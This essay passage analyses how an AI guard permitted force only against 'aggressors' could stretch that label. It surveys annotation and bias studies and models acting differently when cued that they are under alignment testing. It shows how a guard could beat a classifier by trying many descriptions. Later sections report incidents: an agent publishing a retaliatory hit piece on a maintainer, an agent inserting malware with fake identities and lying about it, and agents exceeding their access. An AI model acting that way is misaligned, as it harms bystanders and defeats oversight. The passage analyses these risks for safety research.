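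Wulczyn and colleagues suggested that a comment may have "no single true class", so this disagreement need not all be error. They trained some classifiers on the majority's label and others on the share of workers who labeled a comment an attack. Training on shares gave slightly better results, even for predicting the majority's label. The finished classifier was about as good as three workers pooling their judgments. Ada's guard could similarly learn to predict the share of people who would call Ben the attacker, and use force only when it expected nearly everyone to do so.

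That number would depend on which labelers the designer hired. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) reports two online studies that compared labelers' beliefs with their ratings of offensive posts. Labelers who were more conservative or scored high on a scale of racist beliefs were less likely to rate anti-Black posts as toxic and more likely to rate posts in African American English as toxic. A popular toxicity filter's ratings matched only some of the labelers' outlooks.

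Detailed criteria may help labelers agree. In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023), two people labeled 100 comments using a list of criteria that included vulgar insults, condescension and accusations of ignorance. They agreed on 96 comments, and their Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.69. Those figures would result if, for example, each person marked seven comments as attacks and five were the same, so that they disagreed on four of the nine comments that either of them marked. The list would also make Dev an attacker if he wrote that Ada knew nothing about her trade.

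The Wikipedia project also released ratings of how aggressive or friendly comments sounded. Tone is a poor guide to who the aggressor is, since Dev might criticize Ada rudely and Ben might rob her politely.

### Clear cases and contested ones

Language models can now do much of this labeling. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) labeled 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 models the same written instructions they had followed. They compared each model with one human coder and checked whether the other two coders agreed with each other. In the seven studies with more consistent human labels, the models matched that coder on about 89% of texts when the other two agreed and about 66% when they disagreed. With two labels, random guessing would match 50%. The models also disagreed with one another most on the texts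 on which the human coders disagreed.

The 14 concepts did not include "aggressor". The nearest was probably negative campaigning, meaning attacking an opponent in words, and the human coders agreed on it almost perfectly. They agreed no more often than chance on whether a text used emotive rhetoric. When Nakamura and colleagues replaced the vague instructions for one task with explicit rules for mixed cases, agreement among the humans rose from about 0.27 to 0.64 on Krippendorff's alpha, and most of the recent models improved too. A designer could write similar rules for "aggressor", but they would have to cover Finn and Ada's strip of land, and so would include entitlements.

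Muki and Owolabi (2026), in *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?*, studied a distinction closer to the guard's. ACLED, a project that records political violence around the world, separates battles between armed groups from violence against civilians. They asked four small models to sort 1,000 events from Cameroon and 1,000 from Nigeria. Google's Gemma 3 4B labeled 62 of Cameroon's 339 battles, or 18%, as violence against civilians and never made the opposite mistake. Two models they had trained on 81,104 African events sorted 94% to 97% correctly, so labeled examples can teach the distinction well. These models are far weaker than the best systems of 2026, and the results from those without this training are weak evidence of how a current system would do.

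Muki and Owolabi also found that every model applied the label "violence against civilians" less often to government forces than to other armed groups. In Nigeria the gap was about 31 percentage points even for the two trained models, and the researchers called it bias. But those models are right 97% of the time, so their mistakes cannot explain such a large gap, and most of it must already be in ACLED's labels. The gap in the labels may reflect what soldiers did or what witnesses dared to report, and a classifier trained on them can't distinguish the two.

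*Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) tested how urgent 11 models judged emergency calls to be, adding to some transcripts that the suspect was a Black man. This changed almost nothing when the caller reported a stabbing in a park or a street fight in progress. When the caller reported a man behaving aggressively outside a bar, five of the 11 models treated the English version as more urgent if it mentioned his race, and none treated it as less urgent. The Mandarin version showed no reliable effect. In another scenario the description lowered the urgency, so the models were not simply treating Black suspects as more dangerous. "Behaving aggressively" could describe shouting, shoving or standing too close, so it leaves more room than a stabbing does for an irrelevant detail to matter.

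Models also raise false alarms. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used a model to search users' messages to chatbots for violent thoughts. The model flagged 133 messages, but two researchers who read them all confirmed only 82. That error rate is acceptable when a person reads every flagged message before anyone acts on it, but a guard that acted on its own flags would have been wrong about 51 of them.

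### Judging threats from video

A guard would usually have to judge from camera footage. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested three models on 928 clips from Amazon's Ring doorbell cameras. They showed each model up to ten frames from a clip and asked, in separate prompts, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human labelers identified a theft or an attempted break-in in 39% of the clips.

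| Model | Answered that a crime was happening | Recommended the police when labelers saw a crime | Recommended the police when they saw none |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 35–42% | 12% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 52–65% | 39% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | about 12% | 45–48% | 43% |

The ranges cover neighborhoods with and without a white majority. GPT-4's figures exclude its refusals to answer, which were 81% of its responses about the police.

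Jain and colleagues called the mismatch between the two answers "norm inconsistency". Some of it may be reasonable, because a stranger trying door handles can be dangerous before he commits a crime, and a homeowner might want the police to come. But this does not explain why Claude recommended calling the police almost as often for visitors who rang the bell and waited as for thieves. Claude and GPT-4 gave different kinds of answers about the police for 77% of the clips, which makes it less likely that different learners will arrive at the same concept of threat. All three models recommended calling the police more often at night. Once the researchers accounted for what the person was doing, GPT-4 and Gemini also recommended it less often in neighborhoods with more white residents, although nobody had told the models where the cameras were.

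These models are now outdated, and they were given still frames without sound. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested newer systems on an earlier step, describing what happened. They used 27 recordings from British police body cameras, 118 minutes in total. Gemini 3.1 Pro, two other models from 2026 and a hybrid system that included GPT-5 had to list events such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser and say when each took place. The hybrid did best overall. It scored 63.1 out of 100 for finding events, on a measure that penalizes both missed and invented events. Nothing in the recordings supported 13.6% of the events it reported, and it attributed 27.7% of the spoken lines to the wrong speaker.

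Most of the recordings came from news outlets, which favor severe incidents, so the systems might do better on routine footage. But the footage was public, and the models may have seen some of it in training, which could have raised their scores. The systems had to state who did what to whom, but the score covered only the type of event and its timing. It left out the direction of the act, which people can see in a fraction of a second and which the guard most needs. The errors about speakers also matter, because if someone in Ada's shop shouts "I'll kill you", the guard has to know whether it was Ben.

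### Who is to blame, in different words

The best recent evidence on blame concerns the war in Ukraine. In *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, Chupilkin (2026) asked GPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash how far they agreed with 20 statements about the war. He repeated this ten times in each of 112 languages, collecting 67,200 scores. Half of the statements gave a Russian view and half a Ukrainian one. In one pair, the Russian statement blamed the war on NATO's expansion and the Ukrainian statement blamed it on Russia's expansionist foreign policy. Chupilkin then subtracted average agreement with the Ukrainian statements from average agreement with the Russian ones, so −100 would mean complete support for Ukraine's view.

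The models leaned toward Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The balance was about −70 in Ukrainian, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, a language of the Central African Republic. Countries whose languages drew answers more favorable to Russia also tended to support Ukraine less in UN votes. Chupilkin suggested that wartime propaganda had entered the models' training text, though he did not trace any. Weaker understanding of some languages may explain part of the difference, since a model that could hardly tell the statements apart would score near zero. Either way, a guard that defended Ukraine only when the balance was below −50 would do so if its instructions were in Ukrainian but not if they were in Russian.

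An assigned nationality can have a larger effect. Salnikov, Korzh and colleagues (*Geopolitical biases in LLMs*, 2025) collected 109 events from conflicts among the United States, Britain, China and the Soviet Union, and wrote each side's account of every event. They asked four models which account was correct, or whether both or neither were. In events between the United States and China, GPT-4o-mini chose the American account 81% of the time. Asking it to be unbiased made no real difference. When they told it that it was a Chinese patriot and should answer from the Chinese perspective, it chose the Chinese account 95% of the time. Given the same instruction, the other three models did so at least 93% of the time. Only 14 events involved these two countries, and the models are now old.

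The researchers told the models to take a patriot's perspective, so the models may simply have followed that instruction. GPT-4o-mini's answers without an assigned role are more worrying, because it favored the United States without being asked to. Its choices depended on more than the country names, however. When Salnikov and colleagues attributed each account to the other country, the model called both accounts wrong 43% of the time, compared with 7% when the names were correct.

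When Muki and Owolabi inserted the word "unprovoked" into descriptions of events in Nigeria, the models changed their classification 21% of the time, compared with 4% after neutral edits. In Cameroon, the same word had no clear effect. The phrase "violating human rights" changed 67% of classifications there, but that figure rests on six cases. "Unprovoked" should not affect whether an event is classified as a battle, because that depends on whether both sides were armed and fighting. If it is true, it should affect who is judged the aggressor. But Ben can write "unprovoked" in his own account of the fight, so a guard that relied on written reports would need some way to check them.

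Users can also press a model for the answer they want. *Can AI Make Conflicts Worse?* (2026) examines requests such as "give me both sides" about well-documented atrocities. One example is a request to present the Srebrenica genocide, which international courts have confirmed, as still debated by scholars. In the five most affected setups, such pressure raised failure rates from 13–20% to 87–100%.

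The pressure can be implicit. On the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole", people describe a quarrel and ask readers whether they were in the wrong. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Cheng and colleagues, which found that models were much more likely than human readers to side with the person asking. Another test gives the model each party's account of the same quarrel in turn. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls it "moral sycophancy" if the model clears both of them. If Ada and Finn each described Monday's push to such a model, it might tell both that they had done nothing wrong.

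Verdicts about using force can also change with the language a model reasons in. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear power on whether to strike a defenseless opponent. When told to reason in Japanese about an English prompt, one model recommended a strike 37% of the time, down from 93%, and began to mention moral costs that the prompt had left out. Five other models showed no effect of language, but only because they recommended a strike almost every time. Stable answers are therefore not necessarily good ones, since a guard that always called Cora an aggressor would pass any test of consistency.

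### A representation of harm inside the model

These studies all looked at what models write, but researchers can also examine the numbers inside a model as it processes text. A concept sometimes corresponds to a direction in these numbers. Shifting the numbers in that direction, which is called steering, then makes the model act as though the concept were more strongly present.

Chatbots are trained to refuse harmful requests, which makes it hard to tell whether they recognize harm or have only learned when to refuse. The experiments in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) suggest that they recognize harm as well as learning when to refuse. The models represented harmfulness mainly at the end of the user's instruction, and refusal mainly in the text just after it. Steering the models along their internal directions for harmfulness and refusal sometimes had opposite effects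 on their behavior. Some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's rules, weakened the refusal signal without fully reversing the model's internal judgment that the request was harmful.

This is encouraging for a designer, who might read the guard's judgment directly instead of trusting its reports. The researchers built a safety filter this way. But the harm they studied was in requests to a chatbot, such as asking for instructions to make a bomb. A model can recognize such requests without representing who attacked whom, or who had a right to the land. Its concept of harm may also include much of what its developers chose to forbid, in which case it contains their values.

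If a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply, a guard could represent Cora as an innocent competitor and still use force against her.

### Reporting a word's use and keeping to it

A guard must be able to predict whom people would call the aggressor, and must keep using the word that way even when it would gain by changing the meaning. Most of the evidence concerns prediction. Current models can apply written definitions about as consistently as careful people do, and they can take another person's point of view on request, as the patriots did. This can make bias tests hard to interpret. *Multimodal Large Language Models Predict Urban Safety Perception* (2025) tested GPT-5.1 and three other models by giving them racial or ethnic personas and asking them to judge photographs of streets. A white persona changed the share of streets that the models called unsafe by no more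 than about three percentage points, while Black and Native American personas generally raised it the most. The researchers interpreted this as prejudice in the models. It could also be a prediction, accurate or not, that some people have more reason to feel unsafe on the same street.

Some tests call for both a verdict and a prediction. *FairLens* (2026) includes questions about whether a person in a picture looks like a threat and why someone might mistakenly see that person as threatening. A model could answer the second question well and still make that mistake when answering the first.

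None of the studies described here rewarded a model for applying the label one way or the other, so they cannot show whether a model's use of the label would stay fixed under such rewards. The nearest evidence comes from a study that changed what models may expect to follow from their answers. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) collected 12,800 judgments from 20 models about whether to start a war. Half of the judgments came after a cue that the question was a test of alignment, meaning whether a system acts as people intend. The cue lowered every model's willingness to start a war, by an average of 13 points out of 100. It also changed which considerations were associated with a decision to fight. A guard tested only in obvious tests might therefore seem more restrained than it would be when protecting Ada.

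Training a model on user approval may affect whom it calls the aggressor, though the evidence is indirect. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to one of its models because the model flattered users too much. The company wrote that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed. People presumably like to hear that they were not at fault, so training on their approval can reward a model for saying so. But the update changed several things at once, and nobody was measuring how the model used "aggressor".

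A direct experiment would train two copies of the same model on the same simulated town. Both would protect Ada and could use force only against someone they had labeled an aggressor, but one copy's score would also rise with Ada's income. The experimenters would then show both copies pairs of cases that differ only in whether the person approaching Ada's shop is a rival or a stranger. *Poli-Bias* (2026) uses matched pairs for war crimes, keeping the bombing and the number of dead the same but exchanging the names of the two countries.

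The experimenters would ask each copy whom the townspeople would call the aggressor, record whom it labeled the aggressor when force was available, and, if possible, read its internal representation. Suppose the copy that profits from Ada's income still predicted the townspeople's answers correctly but labeled Cora an aggressor more often than it did strangers. It would still have the concept but no longer use it to label people. If its predictions had also shifted, the reward would have changed the concept itself, and asking the guard what "aggressor" means would no longer reveal the problem.

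## How competitors, critics and bystanders can be reclassified

A guard that benefits from calling people aggressors can misuse even a good definition of the word. It can do this by reclassification, which means applying "threat" or "aggressor" to a person or act that the rule was not meant to cover.

Suppose Ada's guard writes a short description of each event, and a separate classifier decides whether the description fits an attack. The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of harmless events. If the guard describes Cora's new shop once, the classifier will almost certainly clear her. But the guard could describe the same shop as an opening, a price cut, a grab for Ada's customers or the first step in a plan to ruin her. If it tries 200 descriptions, and the classifier's errors on them are independent, the chance that Cora comes through every time is 0.99^200, or about 13%. The chance that the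 classifier flags at least one description is therefore

1 − 0.99^200 ≈ 87%.

The guard would have a 50% chance of a flag after 69 descriptions. To keep the chance below 1% over 200 descriptions, the classifier would have to misclassify no more than about one in 20,000 harmless descriptions.

This search can happen without anyone intending it. If trainers score the guard on Ada's income, they will reinforce whatever wording happened to come before a profitable use of force. The guard could then come to describe rivals that way out of habit, without ever comparing 200 versions.

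In practice the classifier's errors would be correlated, because all the descriptions concern one shop. If it classified every description the same way, the guard would gain nothing by trying more of them, and Cora's risk would stay at 1%. If the descriptions fell into 20 groups, and the classifier judged each group independently, her risk would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%.

Correlated errors protect a single act better than they protect a person, who performs many. Suppose the classifier never errs on 98% of harmless acts but flags half of all descriptions of the remaining 2%, its blind spot. Its overall error rate is still 1%. For any one act, a guard who makes 200 attempts now has only about a 2% chance of getting a flag. But Cora does something new every working day. If each day's act has a separate 2% chance of falling into the blind spot, the chance that at least one does in 300 days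 is 1 − 0.98^300, or about 99.8%. A flag from a blind spot is also more useful to the guard than one from a random error, because similar wording will often work on the next competitor.

A designer could let the classifier watch the camera footage directly instead of relying on the guard's description. But if the guard runs the cameras, it still chooses which clips to send and where each clip begins.

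### Six ways to describe three innocent people

The guard need not lie. Every sentence in this table could be true.

| Route | Cora | Dev | Eli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widening what the guard protects | She is taking away Ada's living | He is ruining Ada's good name | He is keeping the guard from its work |
| Changing the baseline | Ada earns less than she did last year | Ada would have won the contract if he had kept quiet | The doorway was clear yesterday |
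| Choosing where the story starts | She cut her prices, and Ada had to follow | He accused Ada in print | The guard told him to move, and he refused |
| Treating capability as danger | She can afford to sell at a loss until Ada closes | 50,000 people read what he writes | He is strong enough to hold the door shut |
| Imputing intention | She wants Ada's customers | He wants people to stop buying from Ada | He saw the guard coming and stayed where he was |
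| Counting opposition to the guard as an attack on Ada | She asked the town to switch the guard off at night | He wrote that the town should get rid of the guard | He will not let the guard pass |

The list of things a guard protects can easily grow because each addition is plausible. Ada's body needs protection, so her medicine does too, and so does the money that pays for it. The money comes from customers, who choose her because of her good name, and the guard's own ability to work protects all of these things. A list of entitlements can stop this chain early, since Ada has a right to the money in her till but not to next week's customers. Without such a list, the guard's mission is the most dangerous thing to protect, because almost anything can interfere with it, including Eli's wish to stay out of the rain.

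Fixing the baseline in advance removes much of the guard's freedom to change it. A guard allowed to choose the baseline afterward could treat Ada's best month of the year as normal. She would then be below normal in the other eleven months, whether or not Cora had opened a shop.

The descriptions that depend on where the story starts are misleading because they leave out earlier events. Perhaps Ada had cut her own prices the week before, or had called Dev a liar, and perhaps Eli had been waiting in the doorway for an hour when the guard arrived. Requiring the full history does not solve this, because something always happened earlier. A designer could tell the guard to go back to the last time when the two people were leaving each other alone. That would help with a fistfight, but rival shopkeepers are always competing to some degree, so there is no such time to go back to.

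A guard is sometimes right to treat capability as danger, as when a man is aiming a rifle at Ada's window. But Cora gets savings and Dev gets readers by doing their work well, so a guard that counted savings or readers as dangerous would become more hostile to people as they succeeded.

Dev may want customers to leave Ada, so the guard could be right about his intention. It goes wrong when it infers from this that he is hostile to her personally. The guard can also dismiss any evidence against that inference. If Dev says he only wanted to warn people about bad service, the guard can reason that a dangerous enemy would say that too.

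The last route depends on the faulty inference that because the guard keeps Ada safe and Dev wants the town to get rid of it, Dev wants Ada to be unsafe. Dev may think the guard is a danger to her. Even if he is wrong, he is not attacking her, just as someone who argues for a smaller police force is not attacking the residents. This route does the most damage, because the people who complain about the guard are the ones most likely to notice that it has misjudged Cora.

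### A watchman that must protect itself

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes duties for the watchman that would include versions of some of these routes to reclassification. Neyman imagines a world where researchers know how to build AI systems that they trust to act as intended, but the United States and China are racing toward the first ASI. If many people had access to such systems, small groups could commit major acts of bioterrorism. If one country pulled ahead, another might start a nuclear war rather than let its enemy gain a decisive advantage. A watchman that kept the peace would give people time to settle everything else.

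Neyman thought the watchman must do more than stop invasions to keep the peace. He considered other ASIs the biggest threat to its ability to do so. It would therefore either prevent training runs that might create a comparable ASI or audit the new system to make sure it would not do anything the watchman would want to prevent. The watchman would also continually improve itself, which would let it safely allow others to be more capable. He took the name from the "night-watchman state" that Nozick made famous, a minimal government that protects people from violence and theft and dismantles any militia that might stop it from doing so.

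His concern about rivals is reasonable. An ASI that could overpower the watchman might give no warning, so a watchman that waited for an attack could lose. This is a good reason to treat a rival system's capability as a danger, but not to treat its builders as aggressors. Governments ban private citizens from owning plutonium without assuming that everyone who wants some is planning an attack. A licensing rule could let the watchman shut down a training run without permitting it to hurt anyone. If the builders counted as aggressors, the defense exception would apply to them, and only its limits would protect them.

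A new system fails the audit if it would do something the watchman would want to prevent, so what the watchman wants determines what counts as dangerous. Researchers have found that training a model on a narrow task can change its character much more broadly. From this, one commenter inferred that a well-behaved watchman would probably have many values besides those it needs to keep the peace, and that nobody could trust it to be politically neutral.

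Neyman was also open to letting the watchman take part in the world economy, provided it did so ethically, to get the resources it needs to improve itself. It would then have business rivals. A company that took its customers would reduce the watchman's resources for keeping the peace, as in Cora's case but on a much larger scale.

Critics could be reclassified as threats in a similar way. A commenter worried that a superintelligence controlled by one country could do great harm by disrupting another country's culture. The watchman could prevent this, but the commenter thought the line between legitimate and illegitimate influence would be harder to draw than any other on the watchman's list, and feared that a slightly wrong rule might become permanent. If the watchman blocked cultural disruption, any government that disliked a foreign newspaper would have a reason to call it a campaign of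 disruption.

Neyman meant the ban on "underhanded" negotiation to prevent extortion, but governments could also disagree about what counts as underhanded. A commenter pointed out that war is now the last resort when talks fail, so in a world without war, what replaces it matters a great deal. If trade embargoes became the strongest pressure left, countries that fear embargoes would want the watchman to classify them as underhanded, and countries that rely on them would not.

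### Negotiated rules, panels and lists

Neyman did not expect any wording to settle every case. He proposed that the major powers first negotiate a document setting out the watchman's duties, like the specifications AI companies write for their models. They would then check that the watchman's training had followed the document and that nobody had planted a backdoor.

Fixing the text in advance helps because the watchman cannot then choose a baseline or a list of protected things after seeing who would count as an aggressor. How well the text protects outsiders depends on who negotiates it. Neyman's model was the U.S. Constitution, whose framers compromised on how to represent the states and on the slave trade. The slave trade compromise prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and enslaved people had no delegates at the convention. Negotiators can agree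 on a meaning of "aggression" that suits all of them at the expense of somebody outside the room, as they would if they made an exception for an invasion of Taiwan.

Neyman suggested that a panel of humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans interpret the rules where their text is unclear, as courts interpret statutes. A panel that gains nothing from Ada's income is a strong protection against a guard that does, but only in the cases the panel hears. A guard that has learned to call competitors aggressors will not find Cora's case unclear, so it will not refer the case to the panel. Even when a case does reach the panel, the panel may hear only the guard's account.

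Both problems have partial solutions. The panel could see the original recordings and review a random sample of the cases that the guard found easy. Suppose the guard has labeled 1,000 people aggressors, and 5% of them are really competitors, critics or bystanders. A random sample of 60 would include at least one of these people with probability 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. Discovering the mistake would come too late for that person but might stop the guard from repeating it. The reviewers would still need clear examples of real attacks for comparison, since people's standards for "threatening" can drift when threats become rare.

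Neyman also suggested that the ASI could simulate a panel of specific people and follow whatever they would agree on. This would bring back the problem of the 200 descriptions, because a system can restart a simulation with new wording any number of times, while real judges remember being asked about Cora's shop yesterday. To prevent this, a designer would have to allow only one simulation per case and have someone other than the guard write the question.

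Neyman also suggested settling unclear cases through a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their power. In Ada's town, this would give the owner of the largest business more influence than Dev over whether criticism counts as an attack. Changing the rules later would require a consensus of the major powers. Neyman wanted changes to be difficult so that nobody could easily turn the watchman to their own purposes, but any major power that benefits from a mistake in the definition could then block its correction.

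He also suggested a safeguard based on the separation of powers. One system would decide what to do, another would check that the action was within the watchman's authority, and a third would carry it out. A similar arrangement could reduce wrong flags. If the guard needed flags from three classifiers, each of which independently erred on 1% of harmless descriptions, the chance of a wrong flag in 200 attempts would fall from 87% to 0.02%. Classifiers trained on similar text would share some blind spots, so the real improvement would be smaller. Designers could also score the checking system only on accuracy, so that it would gain nothing when Cora lost.

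A simpler approach, similar in spirit to Dalrymple's night-watchman objective, replaces "aggressor" with a short list of physical acts, such as stabbing, shooting, hitting and forced entry. Even if the guard tried 200 descriptions of Cora's price cut, no true one would make it one of these acts. The list also blocks most attempts to reclassify Dev, since publishing an article is not on it.

But like any test of physical force, it misses the man who hides Ada's insulin, and it misses Ben when he threatens to burn down the shop next month. It would also fail at one of the watchman's main jobs, because a terrorist growing a virus looks much like any other laboratory worker until he releases it. To catch him, the designer must add preparations to the list. The guard would then have to judge what people can do and what they intend, which reopens two of the routes the list was meant to close. Even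 a purely physical list leaves Eli exposed if it includes "blocking", and adding "restraining" could cover the guard itself.

A list works better as a limit than as a full definition. The guard could use force only against somebody who had committed or begun a listed act and who also met the other conditions for being an aggressor. Ada would have to rely on the police to handle the insulin thief. This is a reasonable compromise in a town that has police, but if Neyman's watchman is the strongest power in the world, nobody else can handle what its list leaves out.

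### How governments have used the word "threat"

Political scientists have studied something close to reclassification in governments. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde called it securitization. A speaker with some authority declares that something valuable, such as the nation, faces a threat to its existence, and claims that this danger justifies measures outside the ordinary rules. The issue is securitized only if the audience accepts the claim. Otherwise, the speaker has only made an attempt, called a securitizing move.

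Buzan and his colleagues studied securitization, or what people achieve by calling something a security threat, whether or not the danger is real. They noted that the claim can work in economics, culture or environmental policy as well as in military affairs, and they generally preferred to return issues to ordinary politics. A defense exception has the same structure as securitization, because applying a word allows someone to do things the rules otherwise forbid.

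American steel tariffs are a well-documented example of competitors being reclassified as threats. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports that "threaten to impair the national security". In January 2018 the Commerce Department concluded that steel imports posed such a threat. It interpreted national security to include the needs of the armed forces and the health of industries that the economy and government need for their minimum operations. Defense Secretary James Mattis wrote that the military needed only about 3% of American steel production, and he worried about the effect on allies.

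President Trump ordered a 25% tariff in March, after writing on Twitter that the tariffs would come off only if there was a new and fair North American trade agreement. He exempted Canada and Mexico while talks continued, ended the exemption on June 1, and lifted the tariffs on both countries in May 2019, after they signed a new agreement. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau said it was inconceivable that Canada could be a national security threat to the United States.

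Defenders of the tariffs had a serious argument that a country without a steel industry could be in trouble in a long war, even if its army needs little steel in peacetime. But the timing suggests that the government also valued the label for what it allowed. The case shows that when a government widens what it protects, it can class a close ally like Canada as a threat just because its companies sell steel, without anyone accusing it of hostile intentions.

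The case fits the theory imperfectly, because Trump did not need to persuade an audience. The law gave him the decision once the Commerce Department had made its finding, and American courts declined to overturn the tariffs. In December 2022 a World Trade Organization (WTO) panel rejected the American security defense, and the United States refused to accept the ruling. That mismatch with the theory makes the case a closer parallel to Ada's guard, which would apply the label and use force without having to convince anyone first.

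### The agent and the Matplotlib maintainer

Nobody has recorded an AI guard using a defense exception against a competitor. The nearest case is from February 2026, when an AI agent publicly attacked a man who had rejected its work. Both sides left first-hand accounts.

Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting tool Matplotlib, described a dispute with an AI agent in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent, named MJ Rathbun, was running on OpenClaw, free software that lets people leave AI agents to work on their computers with little supervision. It proposed a change to make some of Matplotlib's code run faster. Shambaugh closed the request because Matplotlib requires a human who understands the code to be involved in every contribution. The agent then researched his past work and personal information and published an article accusing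 him of prejudice, hypocrisy and insecurity.

The agent also posted a log of what it had done, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026). In it, the agent put its article under the heading "Counterattack", labeled its search for information on Shambaugh "Research the target", and listed "Fight back" among the lessons it had learned. A counterattack is a response to an attack, so the agent cast Shambaugh as something like an aggressor for closing a request, although it described him in the log as threatened by AI and never as a threat.

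The agent's account used several of the six routes. It started with the closed request and left out why the task existed. Shambaugh explained in a later post that he had found the improvement himself and had spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a beginner could learn from it. The agent used the project's treatment of Shambaugh's own work as its baseline. Maintainers had accepted his 25% speedup but closed the agent's request, for which the agent claimed 36%. The agent also imputed an intention to Shambaugh, saying that he was protecting his ego, and widened the stakes from one piece of code to the rights of AI contributors.

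Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online sided with the agent, generally where someone had linked directly to its article rather than to his account or the original discussion. This is one man's estimate, and different sites attract different readers, but it suggests that a storyteller can sway human judges by choosing where the story starts. That matters for any panel that hears a guard's version first.

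It is uncertain how much of this the agent did on its own. In a follow-up on The Shamblog, Shambaugh reported activity records showing that the agent worked day and night for 59 hours and published the article eight hours in. Its operator later came forward anonymously and denied having ordered the attack or read the article before the agent posted it. The operator said that when the agent reported comments on its work, they usually told it to respond without asking. In another post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent had acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator had directed it and a 5% chance that a human had written the article.

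The same post reproduces the file that described the agent's personality. Its one "real" rule was roughly not to be unpleasant and not to leak private information. It also included instructions not to stand down when the agent was right, and not to let "humans or AI bully or intimidate you". Together these lines resemble a general ban with an exception for defense, but the file did not define bullying, so an agent that counted a closed request as bullying could regard its article as permitted. The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when the line about standing down was added.

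Before seeing the file, Shambaugh guessed that the agent had interpreted his decision as an attack on its identity and its goal of being helpful. The log fits this guess but does not confirm it. The agent wrote the log after publishing the article, and language models learn from millions of online quarrels in which people talk about fighting back. The agent may have been imitating that style, without having judged that Shambaugh had attacked it before it acted. In a later apology, which Longterm Wiki reprinted, the agent called its response "personal and unfair" and wrote that it should have asked for clarification.

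### Agents that harmed bystanders without calling them threats

In July 2026 another agent pressured a maintainer, with more serious aims. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced AI models for the government, had given agents a hacking exercise with open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Seventeen came from Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

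In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project, using several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. According to the technical report, quoted by Willison (2026), the agent seems to have mistaken the project for part of its exercise. When someone warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then posted a favorable review from a second account, timed to look like an independent opinion. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm.

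AISI attributed this behavior to persistence on a difficult task and reported no sign that the agent considered the maintainer or the critic a threat. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the exercise within the rules, but it sometimes acted the same way when it had the instructions it needed.

The agent seems to have put the maintainers in a different category that had a similar effect. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent considered in its reasoning whether the site was real and judged that it probably was. Even so, the agent appears to have concluded that the developers were part of the test. People in a test scenario are fair targets, just as aggressors are under a defense exception. AISI cautioned that its evidence on what the agent believed was mixed. If this reading is right, a designer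 who keeps the definition of "aggressor" from being stretched must also watch every other label that can make harming someone acceptable, such as "simulated" or "authorized target".

In other cases from 2026, agents harmed bystanders because the bystanders had something useful. In May, agents that OpenAI was training created accounts on RubyGems, a code-sharing site, and uploaded hundreds of files. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI AI agents were linked to a cyberattack on RubyGems*, the site's operators had to suspend new registrations for four days. OpenAI said the agents were doing ordinary work, such as filling in spreadsheets, and were using the site to reach public information from an environment with restricted internet access.

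The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents target obscure sites, Anthropic reveals 4th hacking incident* (2026) reported that agents linked to OpenAI also left messages for one another on at least ten outside websites. On a German-language wiki, they posed as moderators. In a January test, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 assigned its target the wrong address, which made the task impossible, and ended up gaining unauthorized access to real systems. The accounts of these incidents describe agents acting against people or their property but do not mention any agent calling someone a threat.

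This is weak evidence that the label played no part, because investigators were looking for unauthorized actions, not the words agents used about their targets. It does show that an agent can harm someone like Eli without reclassifying him, simply because his website is in a convenient place. These agents didn't need the label because none of them was working under a rule that allowed harm only to aggressors. Ada's guard would be under that rule, so it would need the label whenever it harmed someone.

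There are also few known cases. In November 2026, Matias (2026) asked on Mastodon whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation, and the post's only example was Shambaugh's.
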